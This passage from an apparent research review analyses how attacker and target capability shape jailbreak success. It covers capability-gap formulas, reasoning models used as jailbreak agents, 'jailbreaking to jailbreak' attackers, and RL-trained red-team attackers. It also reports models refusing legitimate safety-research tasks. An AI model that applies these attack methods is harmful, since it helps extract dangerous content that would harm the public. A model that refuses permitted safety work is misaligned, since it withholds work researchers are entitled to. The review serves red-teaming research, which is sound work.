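The gap formula is the special case in which *α* and *β* are equal. Suppose instead that *β* were half of *α*, with *α* at 1.73 and an initial ASR of 31%. Each time attacker and target both gained half a logit, the ASR would rise, reaching 41% after one step and 72% after four. If *β* were larger than *α*, equal progress would lower the ASR. The claim that equal steps leave the ASR unchanged therefore depends on *α* and *β* being equal. Fitting all the pairs at once with separate coefficients would test this directly.

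A second problem is that the median of the listed intercepts, again without the early Llamas, is 1.23, while the formula for the median target uses −0.79. The list covers only the two attack methods in the paper's first version, which may explain some of the difference. But the choice of intercept changes the predictions a great deal, as the table shows. Both ASR columns use the slope of 1.73.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR with intercept −0.79 | ASR with intercept 1.23 |
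|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.54 | 15% | 57% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 45% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | −0.54 | 15% | 57% |

With the higher intercept, an attacker that is clearly weaker than its target still succeeds on more than half the requests. The direction of change is the same in both columns, and equal changes in attacker and target capability still cancel out. The formula predicts whether an attack will become more or less successful more reliably than it predicts how often the attack will succeed.

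Panfilov and colleagues partly answer these objections. They present the relationship as a prediction for a fixed target, and they give each target its own slope and intercept. On that reading, the spread between targets does not undermine the relationship, because the intercept accounts for some models being harder to attack than others. Someone who has already tested a model against several attackers can use its curve to estimate how well it will resist a stronger one. This is useful to a developer whose model will stay in service while open models improve.

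It is less help with a model that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows a future model's intercept, and forecasts about future models need one.

### Safety training

The four early Llama models depart far from the trend. They scored low on general capability but resisted attack much better than models of similar ability. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training and exclude the four models from the fit.

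That describes most targets reasonably well, but the four make up about one in seven of all targets. They show that a developer can make a fairly weak model hard to break, so part of the strongest targets' resistance may also come from training rather than capability.

Among the other 25 targets, the effects of capability and safety work are hard to separate. The more capable models tend to be newer, and their developers knew about more kinds of attack and had more time and money to spend on safety. Attack success would therefore fall as target capability rose even if capability itself had no effect.

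Separating the effects of capability and safety training requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Ehghaghi and colleagues came close with Qwen3-4B, where extra safety training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%. With a slope of 1.73, a target would need to gain 1.6 logits of capability to get the same protection, such as a rise from 50% to 83% on MMLU-Pro. This conversion is only rough because the experiments used different attackers and requests. Even so, one round of safety training seems to have protected the model as much as a large gain in capability would, at least against PAIR.

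Earlier work varied model size instead. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* found that size brought little or no benefit in models without adversarial training, which is training on attacks, but that larger models responded substantially better to this training. Size is not the same as capability, but the result suggests a way to reconcile the evidence. Capability may add little resistance of its own but make the same amount of safety training more effective. In that case, the downward trend depends on developers continuing to do the training, and a capable model released with few safeguards would be much more vulnerable than the trend predicts.

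Evidence from 2026 fits the capability trend in some settings and contradicts it in others. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured prompt injections planted in documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork. On average, the injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three small open models, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet 5. A capability trend would predict this order, but so would the amount of safety training each model had received. Claude Sonnet 5's resistance also varied by type of injection. Four types succeeded at most 5% of the time, so others must have succeeded more than 11% of the time to produce the average.

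*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found the opposite order, with stronger models more vulnerable. The attack plants false records in an AI agent's memory so that the agent acts as if it has already carried out a safety check. When the researchers reworded the records to get past a defence, the attack worked 98% to 100% of the time on the stronger GPT models but only 44% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The reworded records only implied that the check was complete, and the smaller model often failed to pick up the implication and act on it.

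*Safety Paradox* (2026) tested a new jailbreak and ten older ones on seven frontier models. Models with more advanced safety training were more resistant to the older attacks but highly vulnerable to the new one, which succeeded on 83% of AdvBench requests on average. The new attack exploits the model's awareness of what is harmful, so the training that blocks older attacks also gives this one more to exploit.

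These cases don't overturn the downward trend that Panfilov and colleagues measured, because none of them uses the same four methods. They do limit the trend to how well targets resist attackers that argue, disguise and coax as a person would. Panfilov and colleagues also confine the claim to reasonably capable targets, so the early Llamas can be exceptions.

The harmful requests are another possible source of error. Some HarmBench requests are easy to satisfy with information that is not really dangerous, so a strong attacker might score well by steering the target towards mild answers. The researchers therefore checked their results with ClearHarm, a collection of indisputably harmful requests, and found the same general pattern.

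### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues conclude from the capability gap that attackers whose capability is fixed, including people, may become ineffective against future models. To quantify this, they treat a human red-teamer as a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898.

That score has a logit of 2.18. Under the median-target formula, a person with that score would succeed on about 64% of requests against a target that scores 0.80, 31% against a target that matches the person's score, 11% against a target at 0.95, and 2% against one at 0.98. As target scores approach 1, human red-teaming would gradually stop finding successful attacks.

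The forecast depends on the intercept, which is uncertain. If the intercept is 1.23 instead of −0.79, the same person would still break 47% of requests on the target at 0.95 and 15% at 0.98. Human attackers become less effective with either value, but they remain a serious threat if it is 1.23, whereas they would rarely succeed if it is −0.79.

The human score of 0.898 is also uncertain. It matches an estimate of expert performance on the original MMLU, an easier test with four answer choices per question instead of MMLU-Pro's usual ten. If the right figure for MMLU-Pro were 0.80, the predicted ASR against the target that scores 0.95 would be 3% instead of 11%.

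A more serious objection is that the forecast assumes a human attacks as well as a model with the same exam score. The experiment included no human attackers, so it cannot confirm this. Unlike the models, people can spend weeks on one target, apply what they learn from one model to the next, and read what others have discovered. They can also use an unlocked model as an assistant, which means their capability is not fixed.

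Some independent evidence suggests that human attackers are falling behind. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of indirect prompt injections. But OpenAI trained GPT-Red for that work, so its lead is weak evidence about general capability. Even if human attackers became less effective, that would not make the targets safe. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, an attacker model working without a human expert obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8.

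Benchmark scores become a less reliable measure of the gap near the top of the scale, where the forecast matters most. Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so small errors in a score there become large errors in the gap. If two models both score 0.50, raising the attacker's score by one percentage point raises the predicted ASR from 31% to 33%. If both score 0.95, the same change raises it from 31% to 40%. A handful of questions with wrong answer keys, or a few that a model had seen in training, could shift a score by one point.

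The experiment also included few models with high MMLU-Pro scores, so that part of the curve is mostly extrapolated from weaker models. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, MMLU-Pro can no longer rank them. Two models might have the same score but differ greatly in their ability to plan or detect an attack. Experiments like this need a harder benchmark to cover the strongest models of 2026.

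### A smaller grid with 2026 models

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models as both attacker and target: Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20. Each model attacked the other two and a copy of itself. The attacker posed as a user and had five turns to get the target to write a persuasive essay against an established fact, on topics that ranged from a flat earth to Holocaust denial. Each of the nine pairings had ten conversations on each of six topics, for a total of 540.

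A conversation counted as a success if the target produced such an essay at any point. The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded.

| Attacker | Target: Grok 4.20 | Target: Qwen3.5-397B | Target: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

The results match what Panfilov and colleagues would expect in one respect. Opus was the best attacker against all three targets, Qwen came second each time and Grok last. The order of the targets was also the same for every attacker. Success seems to depend on the attacker's overall strength and the target's overall resistance.

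General capability does not seem to make a model both a strong attacker and a resistant target. Opus was the best attacker but also the easiest target, with an average attack success rate of 51% against it, compared with 24% against Qwen and 11% against Grok. According to Nogueira and colleagues, all three are frontier models, and Grok scores in the same range as Opus on public benchmarks. Differences in capability are therefore unlikely to explain results that range from 0% to 65%.

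The diagonal of the table, where each model attacks a copy of itself, tests whether the capability gap alone determines ASR. The gap there is zero on any benchmark, so a formula based only on the gap predicts the same ASR in all three cases. The observed rates were 0%, 28% and 65%. Their average of 31% matches the prediction for equal models, but this is a coincidence. The two experiments used different requests, and one allowed a single five-turn conversation while the other allowed 25 attempts.

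Some of that spread comes from the attackers. Nogueira and colleagues did not unlock their models, and attackers sometimes refused to argue for the essay they were supposed to extract. They attributed Qwen's failures on Holocaust denial and racial differences in intelligence to this reluctance. As an attacker, Grok often got stuck in loops of refusals and rarely used the fictional framing its instructions offered as a fallback. Its 0% success rate against itself may therefore be due as much to weak attacks as to strong defences.

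Reluctant attackers can't explain the whole pattern. Opus persuaded its own copy in 65% of conversations and Grok in only 17%, and most of this difference must come from the targets because the attacker was the same. The scoring may have exaggerated the difference somewhat. In at least five of the ten conversations in which Opus pressed its copy to deny human-caused climate change, the target wrote the essay but insisted on attaching a note that it was one-sided. The judge counted these as successes because the argument itself was complete. A judge scoring whether readers would be misled about the source might have counted them differently.

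The topic mattered more than the choice of attacker. Across all combinations, only one of 90 conversations produced an essay denying the Holocaust, while the success rate for creationism and a flat earth reached 100% in several combinations. Nogueira and colleagues also varied the attacker's strength against a fixed Qwen target, with attackers that included smaller models from the same family. Stronger attackers generally got more essays, except on the topics that the target refused most firmly. A single slope relating attacker capability to success across all requests could therefore overstate what a more capable attacker gains on those topics.

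Another comparison, *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), found only a partial link between a model's size and its attacking ability. It measured how well models could trick others into unfaithful answers, which is a different failure from giving harmful help. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger attacker did better than the smaller one. But the best attacker was Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model in the comparison, which succeeded on 10% to 13% of attempts. Qwen2-72B, with roughly twenty times as many parameters, succeeded on about 7%.

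## What makes a general-purpose model an effective attacker

A jailbreak uses only some of the abilities that make up general capability. The attacker has to persuade the target, plan a conversation over several turns, and change course when the target refuses. It also has to be willing to attack, which depends more on its training than its ability. A single success rate combines all of these factors, so a model that refuses half its assignments can score the same as one that argues badly. But the first model becomes far more dangerous once someone removes its refusals.

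Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was linked to social-science scores, which suggests that persuasive ability helps an attacker. Their attackers were unlocked, so willingness did not affect the result. We learn more about planning and willingness from experiments on models that still have their refusal training.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model works through a problem in a scratchpad before it answers, so it can plan an attack without the target seeing the plan. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four such models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Their nine targets ranged from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 4 Sonnet.

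The team prepared 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and self-harm. Each attacker's system prompt contained a request and advice on persuasion and handling refusals. The attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further help. Every attacker tried every request on every target, which produced 25,200 replies.

Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The judges' scores rose and fell together, but they agreed only moderately on the exact number (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement). The three researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges'. One weakness is that two of the judges had other roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target.

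| Attacker | Requests with a maximum-harm reply | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% (63 of 70) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% (61 of 70) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% (50 of 70) | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% (9 of 70) | 0.550 | 2,003 |

The targets differed even more. Claude 4 Sonnet gave maximum-harm replies to 2.86% of requests, Llama 3.1 70B to 32.86%, o4-mini to 34.29%, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

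All these percentages are pooled. An attacker's rate counts each request on which it succeeded against at least one of the nine targets, and a target's rate counts each request on which at least one of the four attackers succeeded against it. The percentages can't be shares of individual conversations, because the attackers' and targets' averages would then cover the same 2,520 conversations and have to be equal. The attackers average 65.4%, while the seven targets whose rates appear in the article's main text average 52.0%, so the other two targets would have to average 112% to make up the difference.

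The headline figure of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. In the same experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet withstood all four attackers on 68 of the 70 requests. Individual replies reached the maximum much less often, ranging from 2.31% of replies for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

To check that the conversations made a difference, the team also sent each request directly to the targets. The highest average score was 0.557, for Grok 3, and the largest share of maximum-harm replies was 4.28%, for DeepSeek-V3. The attackers clearly did better than plain requests. But the direct test gave each target far fewer chances to fail than the main experiment, where each target gave 40 replies per request, ten to each attacker. Sending 40 randomly altered versions of each request would have been a fairer baseline, given how successful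 Hughes and colleagues were with random changes alone.

### Persuasion and planning

Hagendorff and colleagues also sorted the attackers' messages by persuasive technique. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research framing in 68.56%, and a hypothetical scenario in 65.67%. The study didn't compare success with and without each technique, so it doesn't show which ones made the attacks more effective.

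People had also supplied much of the strategy. The attackers' instructions suggested persuasive techniques, and the attackers mostly kept to them. When given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. The paper describes jailbreaking as now accessible to non-experts, but a non-expert would need instructions like the team's, which it refined through extensive testing and has not published.

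Planning in a scratchpad backfired for Qwen3 235B. It often told the target its strategy or which questions it intended to ask, even though its instructions forbade this. The targets refused it about two and a half times as often as they refused Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To test how much reasoning contributes, the team gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that they chose because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse. It is a good comparison for DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. On a random subset of requests, DeepSeek-V3 drew maximum-harm replies only 4 times out of 900. Its average score was 0.885, less than half of DeepSeek-R1's average on the full set.

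Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but their evidence is weak because they tested only one non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, on about ten requests. Reasoning may well have helped DeepSeek-R1, but it was clearly not enough for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model whose average in the same study was lower than DeepSeek-V3's.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models for AI developers, ran a larger comparison in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025). The study put reasoning and non-reasoning attackers through the same procedure, using 200 HarmBench requests. In each cycle the attacker planned, held a short conversation with the target, and reviewed the result using an outside judge's verdict. Failed cycles stayed in its context so it could learn from them. The attacker had up to ten cycles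 to succeed with its own strategy, then up to ten with each of eight strategies written by human red-teamers. A request could therefore take 90 conversations, compared with one per pairing in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more resistant target, the best attacker was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with 60.5%. Reasoning models also improved faster from one cycle to the next. But with the human strategies, non-reasoning models became strong attackers too. In the first version of the study, Scale AI reported success rates against GPT-4o of 93.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a summary on Scale AI's website, reports 98% for professional human red-teamers.

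So reasoning is not essential when people provide the strategy. Reasoning seems to replace part of what an experienced red-teamer would otherwise contribute, which still matters for security because expert strategies are scarcer than access to a model.

Kritz and colleagues found that no attacker produced a useful attack in its first cycle against GPT-4o. The attackers succeeded by revising after a failure, which is a different skill from planning well in advance. Revising also requires the attacker to recognize when it has failed. In early runs the attackers judged their own attempts and reported many false successes, so the researchers had a separate model do the judging.

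Software around the model can do some of the planning. *ATTCK-R* started from an earlier multi-turn method called GALA and changed one part at a time. The attackers were Qwen3 models, and each of the nine targets had a protective safety prompt. Adding a module that planned several turns ahead raised the share of requests on which the attack succeeded from 60.8% to 63.8%. The full system also kept a library of tactics from earlier attacks and could return to a promising point in a failed conversation instead of starting again. It succeeded on 70.6% of requests.

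The tactics library, which records what has worked before, accounted for the largest gains, while returning to an earlier point mainly saved time. Planning added three points, barely more than the judge's estimated error of 2.5 points, so remembering past successes may help an attacker more than planning ahead. The full system used about 53,200 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per conversation, compared with 32,000 for GALA, so extra computation may explain part of its advantage. Even so, the system turned very small models into working attackers. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded on 65% of requests on average, and Qwen3-8B succeeded on 76%.

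Hagendorff and colleagues also appended a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harmful help or escalated towards it. On ten randomly chosen requests, DeepSeek-R1's average score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 without the reminder on the full set, and only 5 of 900 messages drew a maximum-harm reply. This is consistent with the attack working, like Crescendo, by spreading a request across turns. The team did not test whether the reminder also made the targets refuse harmless requests.

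### The attacker's own refusals

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached attack success rates of 93.0% and 91.0% only after a human red-teamer had made them willing to attack. Kritz and colleagues call a model prepared this way a J2 attacker, short for "jailbreaking to jailbreak". The red-teamer developed the preparation on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it worked unchanged on ten of the twelve other models the team tried, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

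Refusal training can therefore fail in two places. A developer may have made a model very reluctant to explain how to build a weapon but less reluctant to help attack another model. Someone who can't get the explanation directly can then use the model to attack a copy of itself.

Unlike an unlocked model, a J2 attacker still has its refusal training and can start refusing again. Kritz and colleagues found that attackers sometimes "regretted" having agreed and refused to continue. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this so persistently that the team couldn't use it, although the October version was willing. o3's refusals came mostly after the target had already answered, so they didn't prevent the attack.

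DeepSeek-R1 failed for another reason. Its reasoning showed that it refused because it treated the harmful request as addressed to itself. Yet the same model, given different instructions in the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, succeeded on more requests than any other attacker. Scale AI first reported that GPT-4o could not be made to red-team, but the revised study lists a version of GPT-4o among the models for which the preparation worked. A model's failure to attack under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence that it won't attack under another.

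Reluctance also affected how attacks ended. After a success, DeepSeek-R1 often recognised what had happened, cited ethical or safety concerns and withdrew. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on two more requests. Qwen3 235B sometimes reversed its role and tried to steer the conversation towards safety. This prevented harm, whereas DeepSeek-R1 withdrew only after the target had given a harmful answer.

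It is hard to establish how often current models refuse to attack other models. *ATTCK-R* provides the most direct count from 2026. Most of the models tested as attackers refused, even when the researchers described the task as red teaming. Only the Qwen3 family complied consistently across 100 harmful goals. Llama-3.3-70B usually refused or gave up, and its attacks were weak when it did comply. The three frontier models that Nogueira and colleagues tested were more willing, but those models were only asked to extract misleading essays.

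Experiments on related tasks suggest that a model's willingness to help varies with its developer and the purpose of the work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, such as work to reduce a model's self-preservation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

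The refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research. They also occurred outside the simulation, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for the report because it objected to research involving deception. But in the same study, Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests on all four models by inventing situations, playing the user and trying to draw out misbehaviour, which is much closer to red teaming than formatting text is.

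*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had four models, three of them commercial, attack a vulnerable computer system in 400 runs presented as authorised penetration testing. When a model refused, repeating once that the test was authorised was enough to make it continue. The study did not examine whether the models would have been as willing to attack another model.

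Models' willingness to persuade people on harmful topics has changed quickly, and in different directions. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would argue for positions such as violent radicalisation. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of unambiguously harmful cases. Among later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak. The tests measured attempts, not how persuasive the arguments were. The results suggest that developers can train this willingness out of a model, but that some haven't done so.

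Refusals to attack also hinder defenders. *ATTCK-R* could use only one family of attackers, which leaves open whether its results hold for more capable ones. It proposes giving researchers restricted access to strong attackers instead of releasing the tools to everyone.

### The supply of willing attackers

A model's refusal to act as an attacker offers protection only if the user doesn't control the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, can remove its refusals with a little further training. Kritz and colleagues left most open-weight models out of their study partly because this training makes it unnecessary to persuade a model to attack.

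Some open-weight models need little or no unlocking. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that Scale AI ran on six models in September 2026 with 1,849 requests for help with cyber attacks. The most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave harmful and usable help on 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and two stayed below 1%. The requests used 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate, so the results reflect both willingness to help and resistance to manipulation. They show a large gap between permissive and cautious models, though they don't measure readiness to attack another language model.

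Refusals in closed models may therefore limit which models attackers can use more than they prevent attacks. Kritz and colleagues judged in 2025 that closed models were well ahead of open-weight models in capability. If attack success rises with the attacker's capability, someone using an open-weight model will get the target to comply with fewer harmful requests than someone using a frontier model that doesn't refuse. The value of the refusals is this difference, which shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

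A model can also contribute to attacks without conducting them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers used Claude as an agent to write and improve white-box attack algorithms, which then produced the attack strings. By the 82nd version, Claude's algorithm had a loss (the error it tries to minimise) one tenth of what an automatic tuning tool achieved with existing methods. A model that refuses to write a manipulative message may still do what looks like ordinary programming research.

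Developers who want a willing attacker can train one, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red, and keep it inside the company. Other researchers have also withheld parts of their work. Hagendorff and colleagues share the instructions for their attackers and the harmful requests only with researchers who ask. Scale AI has not released the text that makes a model willing to attack, but it concedes that any dedicated team would eventually discover similar techniques.

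### The claim of "alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues generalize from their experiment to an "alignment regression", in which successive generations of more capable models erode the safety of the whole group instead of strengthening it. Better reasoning makes a new model better at planning and persuasion, and anyone can use those abilities against the safeguards of earlier, less capable models. The researchers contrast this with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align.

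The experiment shows that some reasoning models could break some other models with little supervision. It was not designed to compare generations of models. All four attackers came out in the first half of 2025, and the team did not compare older with newer attackers, or smaller with larger ones, from the same family. The attackers also came from four developers, whose training differed in many ways besides reasoning, so only the small test with DeepSeek-V3 isolates the effect of reasoning.

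Newer targets were not consistently harder to break. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, was much more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Of OpenAI's models, the newer o4-mini was broken on 34.29% of requests, compared with 61.43% for GPT-4o. o4-mini is a reasoning model, so reasoning may also help a target resist. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest targets, was by far the hardest to break.

The term "regression" could also mean two different things. One is that new attackers break last year's models more easily, which would matter to anyone still using those models. The other is that this year's attackers break this year's targets more easily than last year's attackers broke theirs. The first doesn't imply the second. Under the formula of Panfilov and colleagues, if attackers and targets improved equally, the success rate between contemporaries would stay the same while old models became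 steadily easier to break.

The J2 study comes closer to testing the second claim, because it measured how often models jailbroke copies of themselves and compared models by release date. Over twelve months, this rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models, on 50 HarmBench requests that mostly concerned weapons, cyber attacks and other crimes. Within each company's range, the ability to attack appears to have improved faster than the ability to resist attack.

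A higher self-attack rate can mean a weaker target, a more skilled attacker or a more willing one. Kritz and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate may reflect an incapable attacker as easily as a robust safeguard. Willingness is harder to rule out, because the team prepared every model with the same method, developed on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An older model that responded poorly to this preparation would have had a low self-attack rate even if its safeguards were weak. Using unlocked attackers would remove that problem, but only the developers can unlock closed models in this way.

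## Attack skill that general capability does not predict

Unlocking a model makes it willing to attack but doesn't teach it how. Researchers can also train a model to attack, and it can break the safety training of models larger and more capable than itself. Another approach uses AI agents to improve the algorithm that searches for attacks, without training an attacker. With either approach, attacks can succeed far more often than the attacker's score on a test such as MMLU-Pro would suggest.

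### Rewarding a model for successful attacks

In PAIR, the attacker's weights never change, so information it gains about a target stays in the conversation and is lost when the attack ends. Reinforcement learning runs the same loop of attacker, target and judge, but uses the judge's score as a reward to update the attacker's weights. Over many thousands of attempts, the attacker becomes more likely to write the kinds of messages that worked.

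A common version of this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of messages for the same goal, the target answers each one, and the judge scores the answers. If message *i* has the score *s_i*, its advantage is

*A_i* = (*s_i* − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes messages with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

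This works badly when the target refuses nearly everything. If all 64 messages in a group end in refusal, they all score zero, so none is better than the average and the attacker learns nothing. Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 64 then has only a 0.6% chance of containing a success. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the sparse-reward problem, and much of the recent work on trained attackers consists of ways to avoid it.

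Otherwise the task suits reinforcement learning. A co-founder of Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI models, argues in *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that unwanted behaviour is hard to find but comparatively easy to recognise. A judge model can therefore supply rewards on a huge scale without human labels. The co-founder also argues that specialised models can outperform larger general ones, citing a model fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama that was better than GPT-4 at describing what makes a neuron inside a language model fire.

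A judge that takes little compute also creates a risk, because the attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the target. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA guarded against this by changing the scoring method between training and testing. They trained Qwen3-8B with a low reward for output that contained no usable attack, a slightly higher one for a usable attack that failed, and a high one for success. A language model judged success during training. For goals that the attacker had not trained on, the researchers instead used detectors from garak, a public tool for finding weaknesses in language models.

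The trained attacker did better than the original Qwen3-8B on both familiar and unfamiliar goals. It started with its refusal training in place, so a developer doesn't have to remove that training before teaching a model to attack. But the test targets were Qwen3-8B itself and Gemma-3-12B, so the results are little evidence about attacks on much stronger models.

### Investigators with one and eight billion parameters

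*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) avoided the sparse-reward problem by using a more detailed reward. Its attackers, called investigators, start with a reply that the target should not give and look for a prompt that would produce it.

Getting a reply from a prompt is easy, while finding a prompt for a given reply is hard. The team therefore sent the target a large number of existing prompts, recorded its replies, and trained the investigator to work backwards from reply to prompt. In the next stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for the same harmful reply, and training favoured the better ones. For a prompt *x* and a wanted reply *y*, the reward was

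log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the target would write *y* in answer to *x*. Two prompts may both end in refusal, but one may have come closer to success, and this reward registers the difference. For jailbreaks, *y* was an opening in which the target agreed to the request, and a judge model checked that harmful content followed.

The team tested an 8-billion-parameter investigator on 50 AdvBench requests, with Llama-3.1 8B as the target. The investigator wrote 25 candidate prompts for each request, and the team chose among them by how probable each made the wanted reply. The investigator succeeded on 42% of requests with only the backwards training, and on 98% after the reward stage.

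The reward stage also led the investigator to settle on a narrow set of strategies, a side effect that Perez and colleagues saw in 2022. Li and colleagues trained several further versions, each with a penalty for prompts that the earlier versions would have written. Combining the versions kept success at 98% and made the prompts much more varied. After too many rounds of the reward stage, though, performance could collapse, with the investigator writing gibberish.

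To find out how small an attacker could be, the team repeated the training with Llama-3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters. This investigator succeeded on 84% of the requests, compared with 100% for the larger one. In a second test, where the target had to produce a particular hostile sentence word for word, the small investigator reached 100%. That test is less informative about refusal training, because an investigator could pass it by getting the target to repeat a sentence without providing any harmful help.

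The attacker broke the safety training of a target eight times its size on most requests, which general capability alone would not predict. However, the target was still a small model by 2025 standards, and the attacker was trained on the target's probabilities, which outsiders can't normally see for a commercial model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge, a GPT-4 grader from the PAIR work, counted some failed attacks as successes.

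### Larger targets

Burzyński and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to attack Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, which has about thirteen times as many parameters as the attacker. The attacker's goals were to obtain instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. For the hardest test, the team chose goals that an attacker with reduced refusals but no reinforcement learning had failed to achieve in thousands of attempts.

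To deal with the sparse rewards, the researchers first trained the attacker against a version of the target that rarely refused, then against versions closer and closer to the original. They trained a separate attacker for each goal. Against the original gpt-oss-120b, the average success rate per attempt was between 26% and 61%, depending on the goal. Against Gemma, it ranged from less than 1% to 50%, and some training runs never produced a successful attack. Training directly against the original target made no progress on 11 of the 12 combinations of goal and target.

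This is strong evidence that attack skill can grow without much change in general capability. The attacker that failed thousands of times was already willing to attack, so removing its refusals can't explain the gain. Learning to jailbreak one model also teaches an attacker little that would raise its MMLU-Pro score. On the capability-gap curve of Panfilov and colleagues, the attacker's gap would stay about the same while its success rate rose from nearly zero to as much as 61%.

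The figures may slightly overstate the trained attackers' success. A copy of gpt-oss-120b both supplied the rewards and counted the successes, so the attackers may have learned to exploit some of its weaknesses as a judge. The rubric limits this problem, because an answer counted only if it met every criterion on a strict list.

In a second experiment, the team trained each attacker on eight goals together and tested it on 39 new ones. The table gives the average success rate per attempt on the new goals. The propensity bound is an earlier method that uses a weakened copy of the target to estimate how close each prompt came to working on the original.

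| Training method | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the original target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Gradually harder versions of the target | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The attackers had learned something more general than a trick that works for one request. But no method was best in every setting. The propensity bound did best here but failed almost completely when the attacker had only one goal, often because the attacker still refused to write attacks after training.

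Direct training did surprisingly well against gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that learning to achieve the easy goals in a mixture prepares the attacker for the hard ones. The result matters for closed models because direct training needs only the target's replies, while the other two methods need its weights.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes attackers trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1, a closed model. Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate with single-message attacks from almost zero to between 71% and 79%. Some of that gain came from willingness rather than skill, since the untrained model had often censored its own attacks. Even so, anyone who judged the threat by the model's benchmark scores, or by its attacks before training, would have greatly underestimated it.

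### How well the attacks transfer

A high success rate against the training target does little to predict success against other models. Li and colleagues trained two investigators against Llama-3.1 8B and tested their attacks on other models, using the best of 25 for each request. One had learned to work backwards from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the other from UltraChat, in which a model wrote all the conversations.

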